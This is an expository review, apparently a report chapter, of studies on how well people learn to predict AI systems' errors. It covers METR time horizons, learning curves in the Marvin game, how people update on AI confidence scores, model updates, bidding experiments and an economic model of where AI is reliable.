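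The closer together a model's 50% and 80% horizons are, the better human time predicts whether the model will succeed. Suppose the 50% horizon is five hours, the 80% horizon is one hour, and the curve uses the logarithm of time. Each doubling of human time then divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and someone who wanted 99% success would have to keep to tasks that take a person less than about a minute and a half. If the 80% horizon were four hours instead, the 99% horizon would be nearly two and a half hours.

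A longer horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is easier to predict. In a 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer around five hours. That is much longer than o3's horizon, but a user who knows only that a task takes about five hours still can't do much better than guess whether the model will succeed.

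The curve also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it can't represent a model that fails a few tasks of every length. The estimates also need tasks long enough for models to fail. METR's 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes, but METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are still unreliable.

### Agreement is not foresight

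If a system's errors are strongly related to what people find hard, people have a useful clue to when it will fail, but the relationship doesn't show whether they use it. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognized as hard. In the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, people relied on difficulty when it barely helped them predict the system's performance. To learn whether and how people use the clue, researchers need to watch them use a system, as Anthis and colleagues did with an AI tool for diagrams.

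A system can be easy to predict even when its errors agree only weakly with what people find hard. Human difficulty is useless for forecasting a pocket calculator's errors, yet people know when to rely on one. Once users of the system that fails only on dates had noticed the pattern, they would also know when to rely on it, even if people found those questions easy.

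## Repeated trials: how quickly people learn where a system fails

People can notice that a system fails on dates only after seeing some of those failures. Researchers measure how quickly people learn such patterns by having them use the same system for dozens of rounds and telling them after each round whether the system was right. They score people's forecasts, or their decisions to rely on the system, and plot the scores against the number of rounds to get a learning curve.

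### Reading a learning curve

One person's score on ten yes-or-no forecasts depends heavily on luck, so researchers usually group the rounds into blocks and average over many people. The starting level of the resulting learning curve shows how well people's expectations already fit the system, the slope shows how quickly their forecasts improve with feedback, and the final level shows how much they have learned. The final level has to be compared with the best score any forecaster could expect, since chance limits how predictable the outcomes are.

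Averages can also misrepresent how individuals learn. Ten people might guess until they work out a system's rule and then be right every time. If one more of them works it out in each block, the average rises by five points a block, from 50% to 100%, although nobody improved gradually.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found a similar problem when they reanalysed the earlier experiment with a scripted assistant that was good at pictures and bad at grammar. After feedback, 67% of the estimates did not change, and the revisions to the rest were about 95% as large as Bayes' rule implied. The average revision was about half of what the rule implied, which makes it look as if everyone was slightly too cautious every time.

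The 95% figure leaves out every round on which people should have changed their estimate and didn't, so it doesn't show that they reason almost perfectly once they react. Someone who left an estimate unchanged may still have learned something, because the change may have been too small to report. But the estimates of participants who never changed them were about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy, while those of the other participants were about 21 points away by the end of a task. Participants were more likely to revise an estimate when the result surprised them. Their AI literacy and general trust in automation did not predict who would leave their estimates unchanged.

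### Finding the rule behind the errors

Bansal and colleagues tested how the shape of an error boundary affects learning, using a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The player can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label but earns nothing. By the threshold formula given earlier, accepting earns money on average only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

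The game assigned the true labels at random, so players couldn't learn to label the objects themselves. They could only learn which visible features went with Marvin's mistakes. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to reject Marvin's labels for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player learned to reject those too, but then made a mistake on another small red circle. After that, the player treated all small circles alike and made the best choice every time. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45.

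Bansal and colleagues call a belief such as "Marvin fails on small red circles" overfitted, because it misses some of the failures. Someone who rejects Marvin's labels for everything small has over-generalised. Under these payoffs, a player loses 16 cents by accepting a wrong label but forgoes only 4 cents by rejecting a right one. Over-generalising therefore loses less money than overfitting as long as the player rejects fewer than four right labels for each wrong one avoided.

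Each version of the game had 25 players, hired through Mechanical Turk. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. This supports the prediction that simpler failure patterns are easier to learn.

Players also earned less when the objects had more visible features. They saw Marvin's failures one at a time, among many successes, and had to remember them. Even if each object has ten independent yes-or-no features and Marvin fails on one combination of two, someone who could compare six failures side by side would usually find the rule. All six would share those two features, and any other given feature would be the same in all six only about 3% of the time.

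Adding conditions to a single combination raised players' earnings, whereas adding a second combination lowered them. An AI that fails only on small red circles has a longer rule than one that fails on all small circles, so it is less parsimonious by the count described earlier, but it fails on fewer kinds of object. With three yes-or-no features there are eight kinds. A two-condition rule covers two of them, and a three-condition rule covers only one, which a player can memorise.

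Randomness in Marvin's mistakes made learning harder. In three versions, Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fit the rule, getting 100%, 85% or 70% of them wrong. The share of players making the best choice rose to 100% over time. In a fourth version, Marvin made mistakes on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

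The payoffs may explain part of this difference. In the first three versions, players who knew the rule earned 4 cents for every label they accepted outside it. In the fourth, they earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Players in the fourth version therefore lost little if they gave up on Marvin and always pressed "compute", but their choices would look the same as those of people who hadn't found the rule.

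The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who were not trying. Some of the discarded players may have tried and failed, so the results probably overstate how well people learn. There have been few independent checks. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on the same subject, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

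### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Marvin's players had to discover which features mattered. Li and Steyvers set a simpler problem, in which the only clue was the AI's stated confidence. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching carefully didn't help. Each person completed 50 trials in about nine minutes, with feedback after each one.

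The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four relationships between confidence and correctness:

| Condition | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
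| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the standard condition, the hit rate rose from 72% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%, which means people foresaw 82% of failures, up from 52%. Based on these averages, *d′* rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, compared with 4 for an ideal observer.

In the reversed condition, where high confidence was a sign of error, people started below chance because they took the confidence scores at face value. They accepted 51% of right answers (the hit rate) and 68% of wrong ones (the false-alarm rate). Their accuracy then rose by 27 points, slightly more than the 24 points in the standard condition. Judging by the average curve, they seem to have learned just as quickly as people in the standard condition, despite starting lower.

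The individual results are less encouraging. Li and Steyvers classed participants as learners if their accuracy was above 60% over the last 20 trials. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. If the non-learners were right about half the time, the learners must have averaged about 84%, almost as high as the standard group, and hardly anyone would have been near the overall average of 69%. The division is rough, though, because 20 trials is a small sample. About 13% of people who were guessing would score above 60%, and about 23% of people with a true accuracy of 70% would not.

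### A model of one update

Li and Steyvers explain the curves with a model of how each trial changes a participant's beliefs. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the participant thinks it has a probability *v* of being right, where:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The intercept *b* is baseline trust. When the AI's confidence is 50%, the last term is zero and *b* alone determines *v*. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

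The feedback *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The participant's error is *δ* = *g* − *v*, and the beliefs change in proportion to it:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × *δ*

new *w* = *w* + *α* × *δ* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The learning rate *α* determines how much one result changes the beliefs. This update is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning.

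The average participant started with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. If the AI states 90% confidence, ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.20, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 and *v* is about 89%. Suppose the AI is wrong and the learning rate is 0.18, an illustrative value. The error *δ* is −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.16, to 0.44. Sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.35, to 0.34. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, and *v* is about 76%.

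This one mistake also changes the perceived accuracy of answers at other confidence levels. At 50% confidence, perceived accuracy falls from 65% to 61%. At 10%, it rises from 29% to 43%, because the participant now pays less attention to the AI's confidence.

The researchers estimated separate learning rates for baseline trust and sensitivity, and for right and wrong answers. The biggest differences were in the reversed condition, where learners changed their sensitivity after an error at a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. At those rates, the error in the example would reduce a learner's sensitivity from 0.69 to about −0.29, so after one confident mistake the learner would trust high-confidence answers less than low-confidence ones. A non-learner's sensitivity would fall only to 0.66. By the end, average sensitivity was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners, which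 means that non-learners had stopped using the confidence score but had not started to interpret it in reverse.

In the other three conditions, sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9, while baseline trust shifted to compensate for the AI's bias, falling from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rising from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. These values imply a cut-off, the level of AI confidence at which participants thought the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong. By the end, this cut-off was about 66% for the overconfident AI (the best was 75%) and about 29% for the underconfident AI (the best was 25%).

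The average starting values already imply a cut-off of about 30%, so people facing the underconfident AI had little to correct and mainly learned to apply a sensible cut-off more consistently. The overconfident condition is better evidence that people can learn to discount confidence, because people in that condition had to move their cut-off a long way.

The fitted beliefs are less reliable than the accuracy figures. The model assumes that a participant who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right will say "right" 70% of the time. But because correct judgements earned a bonus, that participant could expect to earn the most by saying "right" every time. If some participants did this, their fitted beliefs are more extreme than their actual beliefs.

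### Confident errors and slow recovery

A dependable system's confidence scores can also become misleading for a short time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how people react to this. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, winning or losing the amount they bet. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know the answers.

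On ordinary trials, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary trials. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary trials, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary trials.

The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the group that saw the confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of errors, using separate groups of 27 to 39 people:

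| Confident errors | Average bet, up to trial 40 | Correct judgements, up to trial 40 | Average bet, after trial 40 | Correct judgements, after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After people saw five confident errors, their judgement of the AI recovered more fully than their trust in it. The best strategy on ordinary trials was to say "right" whenever the AI's confidence was above 45%, which would be correct about 91% of the time. The control group was already about that accurate, so it had nothing left to learn. After trial 40, the group that had seen five errors was correct 90% of the time, close to the best possible, but still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group. Smaller bets account for roughly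 four-fifths of the difference in what the two groups would have earned over those last 20 trials. The groups that had seen seven and nine errors also improved but still judged the AI less accurately than the control group.

*Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of how people rely on language models, cites this experiment as evidence that an overconfident system causes people to rely on it incorrectly in the long term, even if it later becomes calibrated. The figures are stronger evidence that people stayed cautious than that they stayed confused about which answers to accept. Some of that caution was justified. By the end of the game, a typical person in the five-error group had seen about 14 right and 5 wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, while someone in the control group had seen no wrong answers at that level. Participants could not have known that the fault was temporary.

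The bets also reflect people's attitudes to risk. Anyone who thinks their judgement is more likely to be right than wrong would win the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. Even the control group bet much less than that, so the size of a bet can't be read as a probability.

When the five misleading trials were right answers that the system gave with 10% to 40% confidence, participants lost less trust and lowered their bets by less than they did after confident errors. But they won a similar amount from then on, 4.2 cents a trial compared with 4.0 after confident errors, while the control group won 5.2.

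Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In a further experiment, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on that kind and 0.53 cents on the other. The larger drop on the affected kind shows that participants had noticed where the errors were, but more than half of that drop carried over to the other kind.

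### When an update changes the rule

The five confident errors were temporary, and the AI then worked as before. An update, however, can permanently change a system's error boundary. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the Marvin game to test how such a change affects people who have already learned the old boundary. Players completed 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after round 75.

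Some players received a compatible update, which only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that the compatible update improved players' scores. Players with the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to learn a new rule.

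An incompatible update can cost a player most of their earnings. Before the update, a player who knows the rule accepts 80 labels in every 100 rounds and earns 320 cents. In the worst case, the updated Marvin is right about every object the player has learned to reject, and all 15 of its errors are on objects the player trusts. A player who still uses the old rule then accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents, which is 300 less than before the update. A player who learns the new rule earns 340 cents, which is 20 more than before.

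The researchers measure compatibility as the share of the cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

*C* = (cases both systems get right) / (cases the old system gets right)

An updated system that is almost always right can't introduce many new errors, but those it does introduce may all occur in the cases where users trust it most. In the researchers' example, a doctor has learned over a year to rely on a program's advice about elderly patients. The developer then replaces this 95% accurate program with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

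The researchers trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, to see how often ordinary training produces such conflicts. They trained the first program in each pair on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements always had a higher AUC, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the first program's right answers. Real updates are probably less disruptive, since few developers replace a program that has learned from so little data. A replacement that kept only 40% must also have been wrong often. If the first program was right on 60% of cases, for example, that replacement could be right on at most 64%.

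Developers can reduce the conflict by changing what they train for. Training normally minimises a loss *L* that depends only on how well the new program does. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

*L* + *λ* × (loss on the cases that the old program got right)

A larger *λ* penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' simulations, moderate increases in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it more. This approach protects every user, whatever each one has learned, because it discourages new errors everywhere.

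*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which telling people that a model had been updated helped repair trust after failures. These results concern trust in general. Someone who knows that a system has changed has a reason to test their old beliefs about it, but still has to find out which ones are wrong.

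### Why ordinary use is harder

People in these experiments saw many more failures than most users do. Li and Steyvers set the AI to be wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 failures in nine minutes. Players in the update experiment saw about 15 in the first 75 rounds. Someone who uses a system that is wrong 2% of the time will see one failure in 50 uses on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. They would need about 1,250 uses to see 25 failures, and by then an update may have changed the pattern of failures.

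The patterns were also unusually easy to recognise. A confidence score is one number, and in Li and Steyvers' experiment it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Marvin's objects had a handful of visible features such as colour, shape and size. Requests to an LLM come with no such list of features, and the failures may not follow a simple rule. Learning to interpret a confidence score also doesn't help people decide whether to hand over a task, because they make that decision before the system has answered.

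The other major difference is that participants in the experiments with confidence scores found out immediately whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or absent. A lawyer may learn months later that a summary left out an important clause, and someone who accepts a wrong answer to a history question may never find out.

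In ordinary use, feedback also depends on what people choose to delegate. Someone who wrongly believes that a system can't do mathematics will stop giving it mathematics, and so will never see the right answers that would correct the belief. An over-generalised belief like this can last indefinitely, whereas an overfitted one leads to further errors that the user may notice.

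## Paid choices: what reliance reveals about beliefs

Players in the Marvin games never stated a forecast, so the researchers used the labels players accepted to infer what they had learned. Inferring beliefs from choices has some advantages over asking. People may give little thought to a forecast when nothing depends on it, whereas a choice that can cost them money gives them a reason to think. People also make choices wherever they use AI systems, including in workplaces where nobody collects forecasts. But choices can be hard to interpret, because expecting a system to succeed is only one of several reasons for giving it a task.

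### From a choice to a belief

Suppose a task pays $1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A person thinks the AI has probability *p* of being right and that they have probability *s* of being right alone, and they would pay *c* dollars to avoid the effort of doing the task. If they care only about the average result, they use the AI when:

*p* > *s* − *c*

Three people might see the same task like this:

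| | Chance that the AI is right | Chance of being right alone | Cost of effort | Value of using the AI | Value of working alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 90% | 85% | 10¢ | 90¢ | 75¢ | AI |
| Ben | 40% | 55% | 30¢ | 40¢ | 25¢ | AI |
| Carla | 90% | 95% | 0¢ | 90¢ | 95¢ | Alone |

Amira expects the AI to succeed and Ben expects it to fail, but both use it. Carla has the same forecast as Amira but does the task herself. Attitudes to risk also make it harder to infer beliefs from choices. Someone who shares Amira's forecast but dislikes gambling might prefer a certain 80 cents to a 90% chance of $1.

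Biswas and colleagues measured two of these influences separately. For each decision in their experiment with the scripted assistant, they had the participant's latest estimates of the AI's accuracy and of their own ability. The odds of delegating rose by about 21% for every ten points added to the estimate of the AI's accuracy, and fell by about 14% for every ten points added to the estimate of their own ability. People who trusted automation more in general also delegated more, even when their estimates of the AI's accuracy were the same.

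These effects are small, so a single choice is weak evidence of what someone believes. Suppose a person would delegate half the time if they thought the AI was right 30% of the time. If they instead thought it was right 90% of the time, and their self-confidence were the same, they would delegate about 76% of the time. An observer who thought the two beliefs were equally likely and then saw this person delegate once should raise the probability of the higher belief only from 50% to 60%.

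Many choices by the same person tell us more than one does, but the share of tasks they delegate is still a poor guide to whether they can foresee the AI's errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Its method applies when a person has already answered and the AI gives a different answer.

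Suppose there are 100 such cases, each with two possible answers, so that either the person or the AI is right. In 50 of them, the visible information implies a 90% chance that the AI is right, and in the other 50 a 30% chance. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Following it only in the first 50 cases gives 80, the best possible result. Someone who follows it in 25 cases of each kind relies on it as often as they should but gets only 50 right. Someone else who follows it in 80 cases, including all of the first 50, gets 68 right.

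Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from 80 into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The first person's shortfall of 30 is all discrimination loss, and the second person's shortfall of 12 is all reliance loss. Both losses lower the combined accuracy of person and AI, so that accuracy is also an ambiguous measure of whether teaching has helped someone predict the AI's errors. Discrimination loss is closer to what a forecast measures, but it still depends on two skills, judging the AI's answers and judging one's own.

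### Bidding for the chance to use a tool

Anthis and colleagues removed one of these complications by making the AI tool the only way to earn the reward. Their 577 participants were US adults, balanced by age, gender and race. They first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch, a written request from a hypothetical person, and the diagram the tool produced in response. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, some in a straight line and others with a complication such as a fork. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of the results, so they didn't have to remember how often the tool had failed.

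In the second part, participants saw new sketches and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. If they won and the tool produced the right diagram, they received $0.50. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. The participant names the most they would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant uses the tool and pays the price, not the bid. Otherwise, they pay nothing and don't use the tool.

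Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should value a try at 30 cents. If they bid 20 cents and the price is 25, they miss a chance worth 5 cents more than it costs. If they bid 40 and the price is 35, they pay 5 cents too much. A bid of 30 avoids both mistakes. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar procedure for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, and its instructions warned participants about both mistakes. Unlike a subscription bid, which covers everything a person values about an assistant, a bid for one try at a fixed reward can be converted into a probability.

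For a bidder who cares only about average earnings, the conversion is the bid divided by $0.50:

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Success rate seen | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People who saw more errors bid less, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. The difference between three and five errors is less certain than that between one and three, because it only just reached significance in a one-sided test. The tool's success rate fell by 40 points across the groups, but the belief implied by people's bids fell by only 12 points.

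### Why a low bid need not mean a low forecast

Participants who had just watched the tool succeed on nine of ten tasks bid as if its chance of success were little more than 50%. Caution about a small sample explains little of this gap. A person who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely should estimate 83% after seeing one error in ten tasks, 67% after three and 50% after five.

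A better explanation is that the bids reflected how well participants expected the tool to do with their own requests. Someone else had written the requests in the demonstration, but in the second part participants had to write their own, and they couldn't find out whether these worked until the end of the study. A participant could think that the tool succeeds on 90% of good requests, but that only 60% of their own will be good enough. They would then expect to succeed 54% of the time, which matches the average bid in the one-error group.

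The same self-doubt would lead to bids of 21 cents after three errors and 15 cents after five, both lower than the actual averages, so something else must have kept those bids up. Perhaps careless or uncertain bids tended towards the middle of the scale. The researchers capped bids below 50 cents, because nobody could profit by bidding the full reward. Someone whose honest bid is 45 cents can therefore bid far too low but only slightly too high, so mistakes will lower the average. If the honest bid is 25 cents, mistakes in the two directions can cancel out.

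Bids in this kind of procedure also depend on the range of possible prices, although in theory they shouldn't. *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2025) describes the evidence for this as overwhelming. *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (2026), by the same researchers, summarises an experiment in which people asked for more money to give up something whose value to them was fixed when the highest possible price was higher. The size of this shift was unrelated to their attitudes to risk. The participants were selling, so the effect on bids to use an AI tool could differ.

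The penalty for a poor bid is also small. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, a person who values a try at 30 cents gains an average of 9 cents by bidding 30 and 8 cents by bidding either 20 or 40. Those last two bids imply beliefs of 40% and 80%. As with the Brier score, the expected loss grows with the square of the error.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by measuring the other influences directly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people guessed how many of their choices between lotteries each of two AI agents would predict correctly. The researchers paid for accurate guesses and measured risk attitudes and overconfidence separately. Anthis and colleagues asked participants a question before each bid. The possible replies included that the tool could make the diagram but the participant couldn't work out how to ask for it, and that no request would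 succeed. Comparing the bids of people who gave these two replies would help separate doubts about the tool from doubts about one's own ability to use it.

### Errors on easy tasks and the shape of the frontier

Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones. The averages were $0.23 and $0.25, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that failures on easy questions lowered people's forecasts more. But the bidding experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect, such as a true difference of 3 cents, which is as large as the difference between seeing one error and three.

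In a questionnaire, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the study. Errors on easy tasks affected these ratings more than errors on hard tasks did. The difference was only narrowly significant, and the ratings concern AI in general, but the result is consistent with errors on easy tasks changing what people believe without changing what they will pay.

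The researchers also found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and is probably less certain than the reported figures suggest. Some of its comparisons lie within a single condition of about 96 people, yet their standard errors are about as small as those for the whole sample. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's several bids as independent.

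Anthis and colleagues explain the main result using their distinction between a frontier's alignment with expectations and its clarity. A tool that fails on simple diagrams violates expectations, but people may notice that pattern as easily as they notice failure on complex ones. The two groups would then have differed in alignment but not in clarity. If clarity matters more to people deciding whether to use a tool, the groups' bids should be similar. The researchers propose testing this by linking errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making the errors random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than a surprising one.

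Average bids can't show whether participants used a pattern in a tool's errors to predict them. Suppose a tool succeeds on every simple diagram and fails on every complex one, the new tasks are split evenly between the two, and each success is worth 50 cents. Someone who knows only that the tool succeeds half the time should bid 25 cents on every task. Someone who knows the pattern should bid almost 50 cents on simple diagrams and nothing on complex ones, so their average bid is also about 25 cents. If all prices up to 50 cents are equally likely, the person who knows the pattern earns about 12.5 cents a task, while the other earns 6.25. To detect this knowledge, researchers need to compare each person's bids on simple and complex diagrams.

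### Using AI more often than people expect

In ordinary use, people may turn to an AI system even when they could easily do the task themselves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 people in the United States four short tasks each and let them use a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. A separate sample read task descriptions and said whether they would prefer to work alone or with an AI model. The tasks came in easy and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five:

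| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, only 2.3% of people on average said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did. One of these tasks was adding 27 and 56. Someone who uses a chatbot for this sum may well expect the right answer, but probably expects to get it right alone too. The choice therefore depends mostly on factors other than expected accuracy, especially effort.

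People also overestimated how much time AI would save. In a second study, they predicted an average saving of 56 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easy tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it, largely because writing or pasting a request took time. In a third study, participants did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose freely whether to use it on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Much of the difference could be habit, since nothing had made the AI more accurate.

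The gap between stated and actual use is hard to interpret. The two figures came from different people, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour. Stating a preference for how to do a task also differs from predicting what one will do with a chatbot directly below the answer box. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed a request as using AI, including people who were curious or only checking their own answers. They also acknowledge that they didn't control participants' incentives. The results do show that usage figures can overstate confidence in a system, just as low bids can understate it.

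### The value of knowing where a system is reliable

The studies above use people's choices to estimate their beliefs. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, instead uses economic theory to calculate how much a more detailed belief would improve a person's choices when a system's reliability varies from one task to the next.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the gaps by drawing a straight line between the nearest two. If a task *x* lies between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is:

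*e* = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two known points. It is 0.5 at the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 at the middle of a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, a test that gives every gap equal weight will make an AI system look more reliable than users find it. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones.

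The user gains 1 − *e*/*q* by relying on the AI, where *e* is its error on the task, and 0 by doing without it. The largest error at which the AI is still worth using is *q*, which is lower when mistakes do more harm or are harder to check. If *q* is 1 in the bridge example, someone who judges by the average span expects to gain 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 per task. They actually lose 0.13 per task, because the true average error is 6.8/6. A user who knows the true average won't use the AI and will gain 0. A user who knows the error on each task will use the AI for short spans and near the ends of long ones, about 43% of tasks, and gain 0.24 per task on average.

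When the known points are scattered at random, the results depend on one number, *R*, which is *q* divided by the average error. A user who knows only the average gains 1 − 1/*R* by relying on the system for everything, so they should adopt it only if *R* is at least 1. Gans's formulas give these results for three values of *R*, on a scale where an error-free system is worth 1 per task:

| *R* | Gain if the user knows only the average | Gain if the user knows the error on each task | Share of tasks the informed user hands over |
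|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

Local knowledge is most valuable when the system is borderline useful, where it raises the average benefit from zero to 0.34 per task. At *R* = 2 it adds only 0.05. Improving the system won't necessarily make this knowledge less valuable, because *R* also falls when people start using the system for work where errors do more harm.

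The figures are not estimates for any real system, because real tasks don't lie on a line, a chatbot may not make the best possible guess between known points, and users can't see the exact expected error before handing over a task. Gans notes that a noisy signal of the error would give a user a benefit between the two levels. He also shows that learning where a system is reliable can be slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

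Another reason not to read low use as pessimism is that, in this model, a person who knows a system's average error exactly, but not where the errors fall, will never use it while *R* is below 1. If improvements raise *R* from 0.5 to 0.9, that person may notice every improvement and still not use the system, whereas an informed user will hand over more tasks at each step.

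## Trials of explanations, confidence scores and teaching

The informed user in Gans's model does better because they know which tasks the system handles badly. People can learn some of this from feedback alone, but it takes many rounds. Developers can also try to tell them by attaching an explanation to each answer, showing a confidence score, or teaching users about the system's weaknesses beforehand. Researchers test these aids by comparing people's predictions with and without them.

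Researchers can test an aid, such as explanations or confidence scores, by giving it to a random half of the participants or by testing everyone before and after they receive it. Testing everyone twice takes fewer people, but participants may do better the second time from practice. A control group that takes both tests without the aid shows how much practice contributes. If the control group's accuracy rises from 60% to 64% and the aided group's rises from 60% to 70%, the aid accounts for 6 of the 10 points.

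### Simulation tests

Trials of explanations usually use simulation tests, in which people predict a system's output. An explanation can make the test too easy by revealing that output. For example, if a program explains its label for a restaurant review by highlighting the word "delicious", people can guess that the label is "positive" without learning how the program treats other reviews.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid this problem. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal of the Marvin games.) In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. Explanations accompanied only the examples people studied, so they couldn't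 reveal the model's outputs for the new inputs.

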